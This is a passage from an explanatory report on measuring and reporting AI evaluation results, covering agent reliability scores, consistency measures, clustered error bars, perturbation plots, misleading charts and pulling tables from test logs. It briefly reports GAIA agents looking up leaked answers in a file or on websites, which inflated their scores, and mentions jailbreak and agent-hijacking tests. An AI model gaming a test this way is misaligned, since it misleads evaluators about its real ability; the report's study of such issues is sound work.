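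To measure consistency, they ran each task several times without changing anything and recorded whether the agent got the same outcome, took similar steps in a similar order, and used similar amounts of time and money. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets an outcome consistency score of 1 for that task, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0.

To measure robustness, they changed one condition at a time and divided the new accuracy by the original, with a maximum score of 1. They made three kinds of change:

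- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- They renamed data fields, rearranged the tools' responses and changed dates and times, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".
- They simulated faults, such as a timeout or a lost connection, in 20% of the agent's calls to its tools.

The remaining measures covered how well the agent's stated confidence predicted its success, and how often and how seriously it broke rules. The team's overall reliability score averages the consistency, robustness and confidence measures. It leaves out rule-breaking because averaging could obscure a rare catastrophe.

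Reworded instructions were usually harder for the agents than altered tools or faults. On the Princeton University tracker, robustness to rewording ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes. The scores for altered tools and data range from 0.82 to 1.00, and those for faults from 0.81 to 1.00, with most near the top. Because the reworded instructions also contained typing errors, the scores don't isolate the effect of those errors. Measuring it would require a test that keeps the original wording and adds only the errors.

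Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents coped with technical failures but not with rewording. However, the fault test may have been milder than it sounds. According to their published outline of the program, the testing software retried a failed call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time, so only about 2% of calls would have left the agent with a fault to handle.

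Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so it is likely to choose the right one even if it reads the instruction slightly differently. On GAIA, a different reading can start a different web search. Developers should therefore be cautious about using stable scores from a structured test as evidence about open-ended work.

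The team corrected two problems before publishing its final results. One was its first formula for consistency, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed outcomes, even if the agent had succeeded in four of five runs. Four readers pointed out the mistake. The preprint's outcome consistency range of 30% to 75%, which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, is therefore out of date.

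The second problem was that GAIA agents could sometimes find the answers in a file on the test system or on public websites. An agent that looks up the answer can succeed however a user words the question, so these leaks could make it look more robust than it is. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked common websites that host them.

### Whether more capable agents were more stable

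Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over the 24 months they studied. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The team chose its measures before running the experiments, so it is less likely to have picked them to support this conclusion.

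The scores on the tracker allow a rough check. The table divides the 15 agents into three groups of five by accuracy and gives each group's average scores.

| Group | Accuracy | Same outcome in identical runs | Rewording | Altered tools and data | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate five | 71–80% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Middle five | 50–67% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Least accurate five | 17–47% | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

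The most accurate agents were somewhat more stable on every measure, but their advantage on rewording was small. Their higher consistency is partly due to the formula, since an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs can't score below 0.36 for outcome consistency, whereas one that succeeds in half of them can score 0.

Comparisons between two particular models are less certain still. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 for rewording on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the newer model scored 1.00 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That looks like clear progress. But GPT-5.2's published figures fit 47 successes in 78 attempts with the original instructions and 41 in 78 with the new ones, a difference of only six. (That would be three attempts at each task, although the paper describes five.)

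GPT-5.2's consistency score also implies that it got mixed results across identical runs on about six of the 26 tasks. With that much variation, a gap of three or four successes between two sets of identical runs would be unremarkable, so a gap of six is weak evidence that rewording caused the drop. The robustness score does not subtract this variation. Its maximum of 1 also distorts it, because chance can lower the score but can't raise it above 1.

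An agent can also score high on robustness while doing its job badly. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the oldest model in the study has a perfect 1.00 for rewording but an accuracy of 20.5%. It failed most tasks in the original wording, so there were few successes that rewording could turn into failures.

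## Choosing and drawing figures that show how stable a result is

Claude 3 Haiku's perfect robustness score would look impressive in a chart that left out its 20.5% accuracy. Evaluators are less likely to draw such a chart if they first decide which question they are using the figure to answer. The table lists suitable figures for common questions about a safety test.

| Question | Figure | What readers also need |
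|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail? | A dot for the rate and a line for its 95% interval | The number of requests as well as the number of answers |
| Is one model safer than another? | A dot for the difference and a line for its interval, with zero marked | Confirmation that both models got the same requests |
| Is the result within the limit? | The rate and its interval, with the limit marked | When the developer set the limit |
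| How much does the wording matter? | One dot for each wording on a common scale | Every wording the developer tried |
| How does the score change as requests become harder to read? | A line showing the change from the original score, with an interval at each point | The same line for harmless requests |

### Measuring consistency

Paraphrase consistency is how often a model responds in the same way to different wordings of one item. Evaluators can calculate it in several ways. The invented refusal test has 200 harmful requests, each in five wordings. In that test, 170 requests drew no unsafe answers, 20 drew one, eight drew three and two drew five. Of the four measures below, two describe how often the model failed and two describe its consistency.

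| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean unsafe rate | 54 of 1,000 answers | 5.4% |
| Requests with at least one unsafe answer | 30 of 200 requests | 15% |
| Requests with all five answers alike | 170 safe and 2 unsafe, of 200 | 86% |
| Average pairwise agreement | Share of matching pairs, averaged over requests | 93.6% |

Five answers make ten pairs. If one answer is unsafe, the four safe answers make six matching pairs. If three are unsafe, they make three matching pairs and the two safe answers make one more. The average agreement is therefore (172 × 100% + 20 × 60% + 8 × 40%) ÷ 200, or 93.6%.

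That figure is high partly because unsafe answers are rare. If the same 54 unsafe answers were scattered at random over the 1,000 prompts, two answers to one request would still agree about 90% of the time. Pairwise agreement is easier to compare between tests with different numbers of wordings because, unlike the share of requests with all five answers alike, it does not tend to fall as a developer adds wordings.

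Rabanser and colleagues use another formula for repeated runs of the same task. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed, and the consistency score is the average over all tasks. This formula gives 0.90 for the five wordings. "Consistency was 90%" could therefore mean several things, so a report has to name the measure.

A model can be consistently unsafe, so a figure for consistency always needs the unsafe rate beside it. Suppose the developer retrains its model, and the eight requests that each drew three unsafe answers now draw five. The share of requests with all five answers alike rises from 86% to 90%, and pairwise agreement rises from 93.6% to 96%, but the unsafe rate also rises, from 5.4% to 7%. A model that helped with every harmful request would score 100% on both measures of consistency.

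Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping requests by whether the model refused all, none or only some of the versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mixed results for 38.6% of requests, compared with 15–18% for the two GPT models. Grouping the requests in the invented test by safe and unsafe answers instead would give 85% always safe, 1% always unsafe and 14% mixed. One bar per model, divided into these three parts, would show both safety and consistency.

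### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent facts

The template for the refusal test based its confidence interval on the 200 requests, because answers to different wordings of one request tend to be similar. This choice affects the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured rate typically falls from the rate the developer would find with unlimited similar items. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

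If all 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.054 × 0.946 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. For tests with related items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a grouped standard error, which statisticians usually call "clustered". When each group is one request, the formula can be written as:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ (u − m × p)² ]

In this formula, n is the total number of answers, u is the number of unsafe answers to one request, m is the number of answers to that request, and p is the overall unsafe rate. Σ sums the squared values over all requests. With five answers per request and a rate of 5.4%, the expected number of unsafe answers per request is 0.27.

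| Unsafe answers (u) | Difference from 0.27 | Difference squared | Number of requests | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.27 | 0.07 | 170 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 20 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 7.45 | 8 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 4.73 | 22.37 | 2 | 44.7 |
| All requests | | | 200 | 127.4 |

The square root of 127.4 is about 11.3, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 1,000 answers therefore give only about as much precision as 400 independent ones. Ten requests contribute more than 80% of the sum, so most of the uncertainty comes from how many such requests another set of 200 would contain.

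Adding more wordings does little to reduce this uncertainty. If new wordings behaved like the existing five, even an unlimited number of them would lower the standard error only to about 1.0 point. Writing another 200 requests would lower it to about 0.8 points.

Miller found a similar effect in real tests of models from Anthropic, where he works. The 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The standard error on MGSM was 0.86 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.62 when he grouped them by problem. Grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but added only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Evaluators can't guess the size of the effect from the number of questions, so Miller suggests printing the number of groups beside the number of questions.

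### Small tests, perfect scores and limits

Miller's formulas assume that an average of many results follows a bell-shaped curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Smaller tests did worse, and grouping the questions with Miller's method did not solve the problem. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model designed for grouped questions worked at every test size.

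The usual formula for the standard error is most obviously wrong when a model gives no unsafe answers. If there are none in 50 requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near 0% and 100%. For 0 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

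Official reports can show zero uncertainty for a perfect score on a small test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared a Chinese model with others in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The results table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on a mathematics test with 30 problems. If each problem counts once, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

The invented refusal test is large enough that the choice of formula matters less. As a rough adjustment, applying the Wilson formula to 400 independent answers gives 3.6% to 8.1% instead of 3.2% to 7.6%. Both intervals include the developer's limit of 5%, and a figure that marks the limit would show this clearly. If the measured rate stayed at 5.4%, the developer would need about 6,100 requests for the interval to exclude 5%. The developer should therefore state in advance whether the rate itself or the upper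 end of the interval has to fall below the limit.

### The statistical model in NIST AI 800-3

CAISI's ± 0.0 could be defensible if readers only want to know how GPT-5.5 does on those 30 problems, since it might solve them every time. The interval has to be wider if they want to know how the model does on problems of that kind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first quantity benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the exact questions in a test, and the second generalized accuracy, meaning performance on all the similar questions the test might have contained.

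The same distinction applies to refusals. If the developer cares only about its own 200 requests, the uncertainty comes from variation among the answers to each request. Assuming the five wordings resemble a random sample of possible ones, the standard error is about 0.6 points and the interval is 4.3% to 6.5%. If the developer wants to draw conclusions about similar harmful requests, it needs the standard error of 1.1 points and the interval of 3.2% to 7.6%. Both intervals are centred on 5.4%, so a reader can't tell which one a chart shows without a label.

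Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Give each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between them: log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.
2. Treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained.
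3. Find the abilities and the spread of difficulties that best fit the correct and incorrect answers.
4. Average each model's chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties, including difficulties that no question in the test happens to have.

Engineers already use mixed-effects models to test military equipment. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that these models account for differences between test days and let testers draw conclusions beyond the few days they observed. In an AI test, the questions correspond to the test days.

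Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 AI models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared it with two methods that don't use such a model. One averages over all questions and uses the usual standard error, and the other makes better use of repeated answers to each question.

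NIST's *New Report* summarizes the results for GPQA-Diamond. All three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. The simple average also gave unnecessarily wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the questions in the test but not on the broader population of questions.

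The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, some questions were much harder than others, but the models tended to give consistent results on each question. On the logic task, the questions differed less in difficulty and the models were less consistent on each. A developer could use the same method on refusals to tell whether its model always fails on a few requests or occasionally fails on many.

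The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. Assuming a bell-shaped spread of difficulties, for example, might suit the invented refusal test poorly, since 170 requests never drew an unsafe answer and two always did. The three benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so the results don't show how well the method works for refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a related Bayesian tool, HiBayES, for results with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects.

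### Comparing models and wordings

The template for the refusal test had no comparison with the developer's previous model. Suppose the developer runs the previous model on the same 1,000 prompts and finds that 7.4% of its answers are unsafe, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The new model's rate is two points lower. If the developer plots the two rates separately, their intervals overlap heavily, and readers may conclude that the difference could easily be due to chance.

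That conclusion overlooks the fact that both models answered the same requests and probably found many of the same ones difficult. Miller recommends calculating the difference for each item and then the standard error of those differences. An equivalent formula is:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results. If r were 0, the interval for the difference would run from −5.3 to +1.3 points. If r were 0.7, it would run from −3.9 to −0.1, and the developer would have some evidence of an improvement. A chart of the difference with zero marked would show whether the interval includes zero, but two separate bars would not.

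Comparing many models also makes it likely that some gaps will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free program for these calculations, reanalysed the published scores of nine older models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, and the largest of these three was 1.3 points. Only total scores were public, so he could not match answers question by question, which might have separated more of the models. However, few safety tests have close to 14,042 questions, so small gaps in a safety ranking deserve more doubt.

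The same problem arises with wordings. In the invented test, wording A drew six unsafe answers and wording E drew 18. In the least favourable case consistent with these counts, 16 requests failed only with wording E and four only with wording A. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But A and E are the lowest and highest of five wordings, which make ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten comparisons raises the 1% to about 12%. The developer should therefore plot all five wordings and not highlight the extremes as though it had planned to compare them.

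Results sometimes vary too much between wordings to support a full ranking. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how different kinds of pressure from a user lead models to abandon correct answers, and repeated part of the test with three more wordings of each kind. The spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind. That was enough to identify the two most effective kinds but not to rank all the weaker ones, and the researchers claimed no more than that. Plotting the result for every wording lets readers check such a judgement.

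### The perturbation fragility plot

A perturbation fragility plot shows how a score changes with the kind or strength of a perturbation. The horizontal axis shows the strength, such as the share of characters altered, and the vertical axis shows the change from the unperturbed score, with an interval at each point. Each kind of perturbation has its own dot or line. Researchers often publish such plots, although the name is not a standard term.

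Suppose the developer of the refusal test randomly changes some characters in each of the test's 1,000 prompts. The developer also writes a matching set of harmless requests, changes them in the same way, and records how often the model answers them helpfully. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Characters altered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Change in points (95% interval) | Helpful answers to harmless requests |
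|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | – | 96% |
| 2% | 93.6% | −1.0 (−2.1 to +0.1) | 95% |
| 5% | 90.1% | −4.5 (−6.6 to −2.4) | 92% |
| 10% | 81.0% | −13.6 (−17.3 to −9.9) | 85% |

At 2%, the interval includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance. The decline then steepens, and at 10% the model gives unsafe answers to 19.0% of prompts, 3.5 times the original rate. The same requests appear at every level, so the developer should calculate each interval from the change for each request, grouping its five wordings together.

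Heavier noise can make the model look safer again. Suppose the developer alters 30% of the characters and the safe rate rises to 97%. The model may be unable to read the requests, and if it asks what the user means, the grader marks the answer safe. If the line for harmless requests showed that helpful answers had fallen to 30%, the model would be struggling to understand or refusing far too often. The grader should record refusals and failures to understand separately to distinguish the two.

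CAISI similarly found that the most effective of the published jailbreaks it applied to harmful requests tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers to questions about cyberattacks. It plotted this detail separately from the share of requests the model complied with, so readers could see that an answer obtained with a jailbreak might be less useful to an attacker.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a real counterpart of the fragility plot, showing accuracy against the severity of several kinds of noise. Accuracy fell steadily with more typing errors or swapped letters, but inserting filler words had little effect. Swapping letters lowered one large model's accuracy by 13 points on school mathematics problems but hardly affected it on yes-or-no reading questions. Averaging both tasks into a single line would wrongly suggest a moderate weakness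 on each.

In *LANTERN* (2026), noise generally lowered accuracy on MMLU, but at least one kind raised it on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. A plot of changes in accuracy should therefore leave room above zero for gains.

The choice of starting point can also affect the shape of the line. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) used only items that each model had answered correctly, so every model started at 100%. This makes the lines easy to compare, but they can only go down from there. If a model's answers vary at random, some of the drop would occur even without typing errors, because the model got some of the selected items right by chance. Each model may also have a different set of items, so the lines may not show how the models would compare on the same items.

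Readers also need to know whether a change is in percentage points or relative to the original score. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random perturbations reduced the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2-2B by 35.68% relative to its original score. That could be a drop from 90% to 58% or from 30% to 19%. In the invented example, the safe rate falls by 13.6 points, or 14.4% in relative terms, while the unsafe rate rises by about 250%. All three numbers describe the same change, so a developer could choose whichever sounded best. Printing the original rate and the change in points prevents most of the confusion.

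### How charts mislead

A chart can exaggerate a small difference if its vertical axis doesn't start at zero. If a developer draws bars for safe rates of 94.6% and 93.6% on an axis that starts at 93%, the first bar will be more than two and a half times as tall as the second, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) found that this exaggeration also affected designs meant to warn readers that the axis had been cut. Designers often consider a shortened axis more acceptable for line charts than for bar charts, because readers judge bars by their length.

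Starting the axis at zero can create the opposite problem for safe rates, since 99.5% and 99.9% would look almost identical even though one model fails five times as often. Plotting the unsafe rate solves both problems, because the axis can start at zero and the bars for 0.5% and 0.1% are in the correct proportion.

Error bars can also confuse readers. In CAISI's assessment, the bars show one standard error in some charts and a 95% interval, about twice as long, in others. The captions identify which is used, but a reader who compares the charts without checking them could think some results are much more precise than they are. The results table lists GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond as 91.4 ± 2.0, with no explanation of the 2.0. It matches one standard error for a test with 198 questions, so the 95% interval would be about ± 3.9.

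Pooled averages can hide the most important variation. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend providers such as doctors and nursing homes. In one version of the test, the models refused 31% of the requests about doctors and 40% of those about nursing homes overall. But they never refused when the prompt asked for a list, and they refused 64% to 84% of the time when it asked for advice or whom to trust. The researchers reported refusals by wording and checked that their main findings still held with only the three wordings that the models never refused.

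Princeton University recommended in its comment to NIST that evaluators report the average, the worst-case results and how much each task's outcomes vary across runs. Even a chart of changes can hide variation if it pools different kinds of items. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* is a good model for the layout.

The 2026 study asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour or a dog left out in the rain. A table gives each model's original rate, its rate after paraphrasing, and the change with a 95% interval. The researchers grouped the 262 prompts into 34 families of related scenarios to calculate the intervals. They found no statistically reliable change in any model, but this does not show that paraphrasing had no effect.

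Developers can also mislead readers by choosing perturbations after seeing the results. In the invented fragility plot, the drop is one point when 2% of characters are perturbed and 13.6 points at 10%, so a developer could hide most of the drop by stopping at 2%. A developer that tested several kinds of noise could publish only the results for filler words and describe its model as robust. Developers can limit such selection by fixing the kinds and strengths of perturbation in advance, preferably based on evidence of how people type, and then plotting all of them.

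Keeping to such a plan can be uncomfortable. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models abandon their answers when a user pushes back, using five wordings of each kind of pushback. One wording produced apparent abandonment in 0.9% of cases, but three others produced it in 25% to 30%. Those three didn't explicitly ask the model to reconsider, and the models often objected to the premise instead. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends.

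The researchers kept the flawed wordings because changing them after seeing the results would have defeated the purpose of preregistration. Instead, they regraded the apparent cases of abandonment and found that 50% to 99% of them, depending on the model, were objections of this kind. They also decided on this regrading after seeing the results, but readers can judge it because the researchers disclosed both the problem and the size of the correction.

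Evaluators sometimes have good reason to look for the worst case, such as when they want to know what a determined attacker could achieve. For each model, CAISI wanted to report the most effective of 31 published attacks for hijacking an AI agent. It used one set of scenarios to choose the attack and another to measure its success. Evaluators should take the same precaution when they tune a test.

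## Tables filled automatically from test logs

Even a well-chosen figure misleads readers if somebody has copied the wrong number into it. Developers can avoid much of the copying if software takes the numbers straight from the test log, the file in which a harness records what it ran and how the model answered. The process has five steps:

1. The harness writes a log for each run.
2. A converter translates the log into a common record, which has the same fields whichever harness produced it.
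3. Software matches the names of models and tests, so that results for the same model end up together.
4. Software calculates the scores and their uncertainty from the marks on individual answers.
5. A template draws the table and links each number to the run it came from.

Nearly all the evidence about systems that fill tables from test logs comes from the people who built them. They explain in detail how the software works but have done little to test whether it makes safety reports more accurate.

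### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect is a test harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for every test it runs, even if an error interrupts the run. For the invented refusal test, the table shows which parts of the template a developer could fill from such a log. The field names come from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference guide to the log format. Inspect calls each test item a "sample", so the refusal test would have 1,000 samples.

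| Part of the template | Fields in the log |
|---|---|
| Items | `dataset.name`, `dataset.samples`, `dataset.sample_ids` |
| Exact version of the test | `task_version`, `revision.commit` |
| Model | `model` |
| Elicitation | `model_generate_config`, `plan` |
| Grading | `scorers` |
| Overall result | `results.scores` |
| Answers with and without a mark | `scored_samples`, `unscored_samples` |
| Result by wording, and uncertainty | `scores` and `metadata` for each sample |
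| Link to the run | `eval_id`, `run_id` |

People still have to write the other parts, such as the decision rule and the interpretation. To report results by wording, they also have to plan ahead and give each sample a request number and a wording letter in the `metadata` field, which holds the developer's own labels. Without these, software can calculate the overall 5.4% but not the rate for each of the five wordings or the standard error grouped by request.

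Several other fields would help a reader notice selection. The `limit` and `sample_id` settings show whether the developer ran only some of the items. `revision.dirty` shows whether the code contained changes that aren't in the recorded version. `config_updates` lists settings changed during the run, with who changed them, when and why. `headline_metric` holds the score the developer declared the best summary of the test, so anyone with the log could check whether the report features a different one. If the developer declares none, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score.

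When testers evaluated Claude Fable 5, an older model answered some of their requests. The log also lists such switches for each sample in `model_fallbacks`, so a table could count those answers separately.

UK AISI advises checking that a log's `status` is "success" before using it. If someone later finds that the grader marked an unsafe answer as safe, the developer can correct the mark. Inspect then recalculates the overall scores and keeps the old mark in the sample's history, along with the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. A developer can also export a run's settings to a file that another tester can use to repeat the run. They can also publish a folder of logs as a website, so that a link in the table opens the answers.

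### A common record for different harnesses

Other harnesses organise their logs differently. HELM, for example, spreads similar information over several files. Harnesses can also produce different scores for what looks like the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

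Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public collection for evaluation results. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, launched it in February 2026. The format is a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules about what each may contain. The team has written converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness, and other contributors have added converters for public leaderboards.

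The Inspect converter takes the time of the run from `stats.started_at` and the harness version from `eval.packages`. It turns `results.scores` into a list called `evaluation_results`, and attaches any standard error in the log to the matching score instead of listing it as a separate result. When a language model did the grading, the converter can also copy the grader's name and instructions into `metric_config.llm_scoring`. Readers need those instructions because, as Zhang showed, their wording can change a model's score.

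The schema has other fields that a test log alone may not supply. `evaluator_relationship` records whether the model's developer or an outside party ran the test. `source_type` shows whether a result came from an actual run or was copied from a paper or leaderboard. `lower_is_better` shows whether a lower score is better, which prevents confusion when one developer reports safe answers and another reports unsafe ones.

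Every run gets its own identifier, so a second run of the same test doesn't replace the first. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that contributors cannot delete or quietly overwrite a record. Both LLaMA scores therefore stay visible. Corrections appear as separate, explicit changes.

Individual prompts and answers go in an optional companion file. The main record can include the file's number of rows and its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For tests with hazardous content, a developer could publish the main record and give the companion file only to a government institute, which could use the checksum to confirm that it had received the right file.

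Software checks each submission for missing required fields and values of the wrong type, but it can't verify that a correctly formatted number is true. Few fields are required, because the team preferred an incomplete record to none. Temperature, for instance, is optional, and on average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include it. The collection had more than 200,000 results in May 2026, but 71% came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Most of the collection is therefore probably published scores that no converter could trace to a log.

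### Matching models and measures

When logs use different names for the same model, software must match the names before it can combine the results. In the list of the 25 most frequently tested models in Every Eval Ever, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Combined, they would have 1,214 results and rank second, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211.

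*Evaluation Cards*, a system that displays these records, links name variants such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to one standard identifier. Merging names too freely can treat different versions as the same model, because a company can update the model behind a general name while a dated name refers to a single version. A wrong merger could give a new model the refusal rate of an old one. The Inspect converter can reduce this risk by making a name more precise. For example, it may change `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` to `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18` if the model's answers include the dated name.

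Results in the same column also need to use the same measure. Perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text, can be calculated per token (a word or part of a word) or per word. In a comparison by Batzner and colleagues, the same predictions by Llama-2-7B gave a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Similarly, the refusal test has an unsafe rate of 5.4% per answer and 15% per request, and software that matched results only by the label "unsafe rate" might put both in one column.

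### How Evaluation Cards displays the evidence

*Evaluation Cards* draws on a preregistered literature review and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists from nine organisations. The review found 748 papers, of which 52 met its criteria and yielded 730 recommendations. The paper arranges the recommendations by stage, from test design to publication and later maintenance. Its fields mainly cover information that developers are likely to publish already, because people have rarely adopted forms that require extra work. One of the few exceptions is an optional field for a preregistration link.

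The system combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and basic facts about models, such as release date and size. It places each score on a path with up to five levels:

- Family: a group of related benchmarks
- Composite: a published collection that combines several benchmarks, if the score belongs to one
- Benchmark: a particular set of items with a scoring method
- Split: a part of the benchmark, such as one subject or language
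- Metric: the rule for calculating the score

For example, a developer might claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The system traces this claim from the MATH family through the composite `artificial_analysis` to the benchmark MATH-500, the split `advanced-math` and the metric accuracy, so readers can see that the score covers one part of one version of the test. In the refusal test, each wording could be a split, so readers could see that a 3% rate applies only to wording A.

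The software then calculates four signals, which alert readers to possible problems:

| Signal | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record include the basic settings for a rerun? | A warning and a list of missing settings |
| Completeness | How much of the benchmark's documentation is available? | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | Labels for the reporter and the risks |
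| Comparability | Do scores from different reporters or settings diverge? | A warning and the settings that differ |

The template for the refusal test would trigger the first warning, because "default settings" gives neither a temperature nor a maximum answer length. Filling the template from a log might not help, because the log may have no value for temperature if the developer never set one, and the company that serves the model may not publish its default.

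Readers can switch between two modes that use the same records. Research mode lists the missing settings and explains how the metric works. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators and other readers with less technical knowledge. It replaces the list of missing settings with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, what it is for and its main weakness.

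The system shows missing information without giving developers a grade or a pass mark. This avoids a problem that McCaslin and colleagues warned about with STREAM, that readers may mistake a high disclosure score for evidence of safety. But it also puts less pressure on developers to fill the gaps, and readers could still use the completeness signal to rank benchmarks because it is a number.

The people interviewed were generally positive, and one thought the system would save a lot of time. This is weak evidence that the system is useful, because the team collected the comments itself from a small group. The team plans more systematic user tests.

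### Why an empty cell must differ from a zero

EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* requires cells in *Evaluation Cards* to stay empty, without an estimate, if the developer has not published a score. Entering a zero would report a result, and often a reassuring one in a safety report. For example, a model that scores zero on building cyberattacks appears harmless, and an unsafe rate of zero appears perfect.

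Suppose the connection fails during the refusal test and the harness never sends the 200 prompts in wording E. The model gives 36 unsafe answers to the 800 prompts in the other four wordings.

| Treatment of wording E | Rate for wording E | Overall unsafe rate | Developer's 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run | 9% | 54 of 1,000 (5.4%) | Missed |
| Missing answers left out | Empty | 36 of 800 (4.5%) | Apparently met |
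| Missing answers counted as zero | 0% | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | Apparently met |

If the template fills in missing answers as zeros, the most dangerous wording appears to be the safest. Leaving those answers out is more honest, but the overall rate still falls below the limit because the worst wording is missing. The template should show the empty cell, print "800 of 1,000 answers" beside the rate and withhold the verdict, because the true rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 23.6%, depending on the missing answers.

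An agent that runs out of time before finishing a task has failed and should score zero, but a request that never reached the model provides no information about the model. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes separate Inspect commands for the two cases. The command `exclude` removes samples from the calculation, and `zero` scores them as empty attempts. Someone still has to choose between them, and the choice can change the result, so the report should state how many samples received each treatment.

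Conversion can also create false zeros. When the converter for lm-eval-harness finds no numerical score for an answer, it enters 0.0 and marks the answer incorrect. This conflicts with the project's policy of recording missing settings as missing. Batzner and colleagues found a related problem when they reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks. On one reasoning test, the official records for a Pythia model contained empty answers scored as zero. In the rerun, the model answered and scored low but above zero. The official zeros came from a fault in serving the model, but in a table of averages they would have looked like a lack of skill.

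If the temperature is unknown, its field should also be left empty rather than filled with 0, because 0 is a real setting. Anthropic made a similar mistake in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, when it counted an employee's missing answer as a "no".

A template that requires a reason for each missing result is more informative than one that allows empty cells, although readers have to trust that the reasons are accurate.

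### Documentation written by language models

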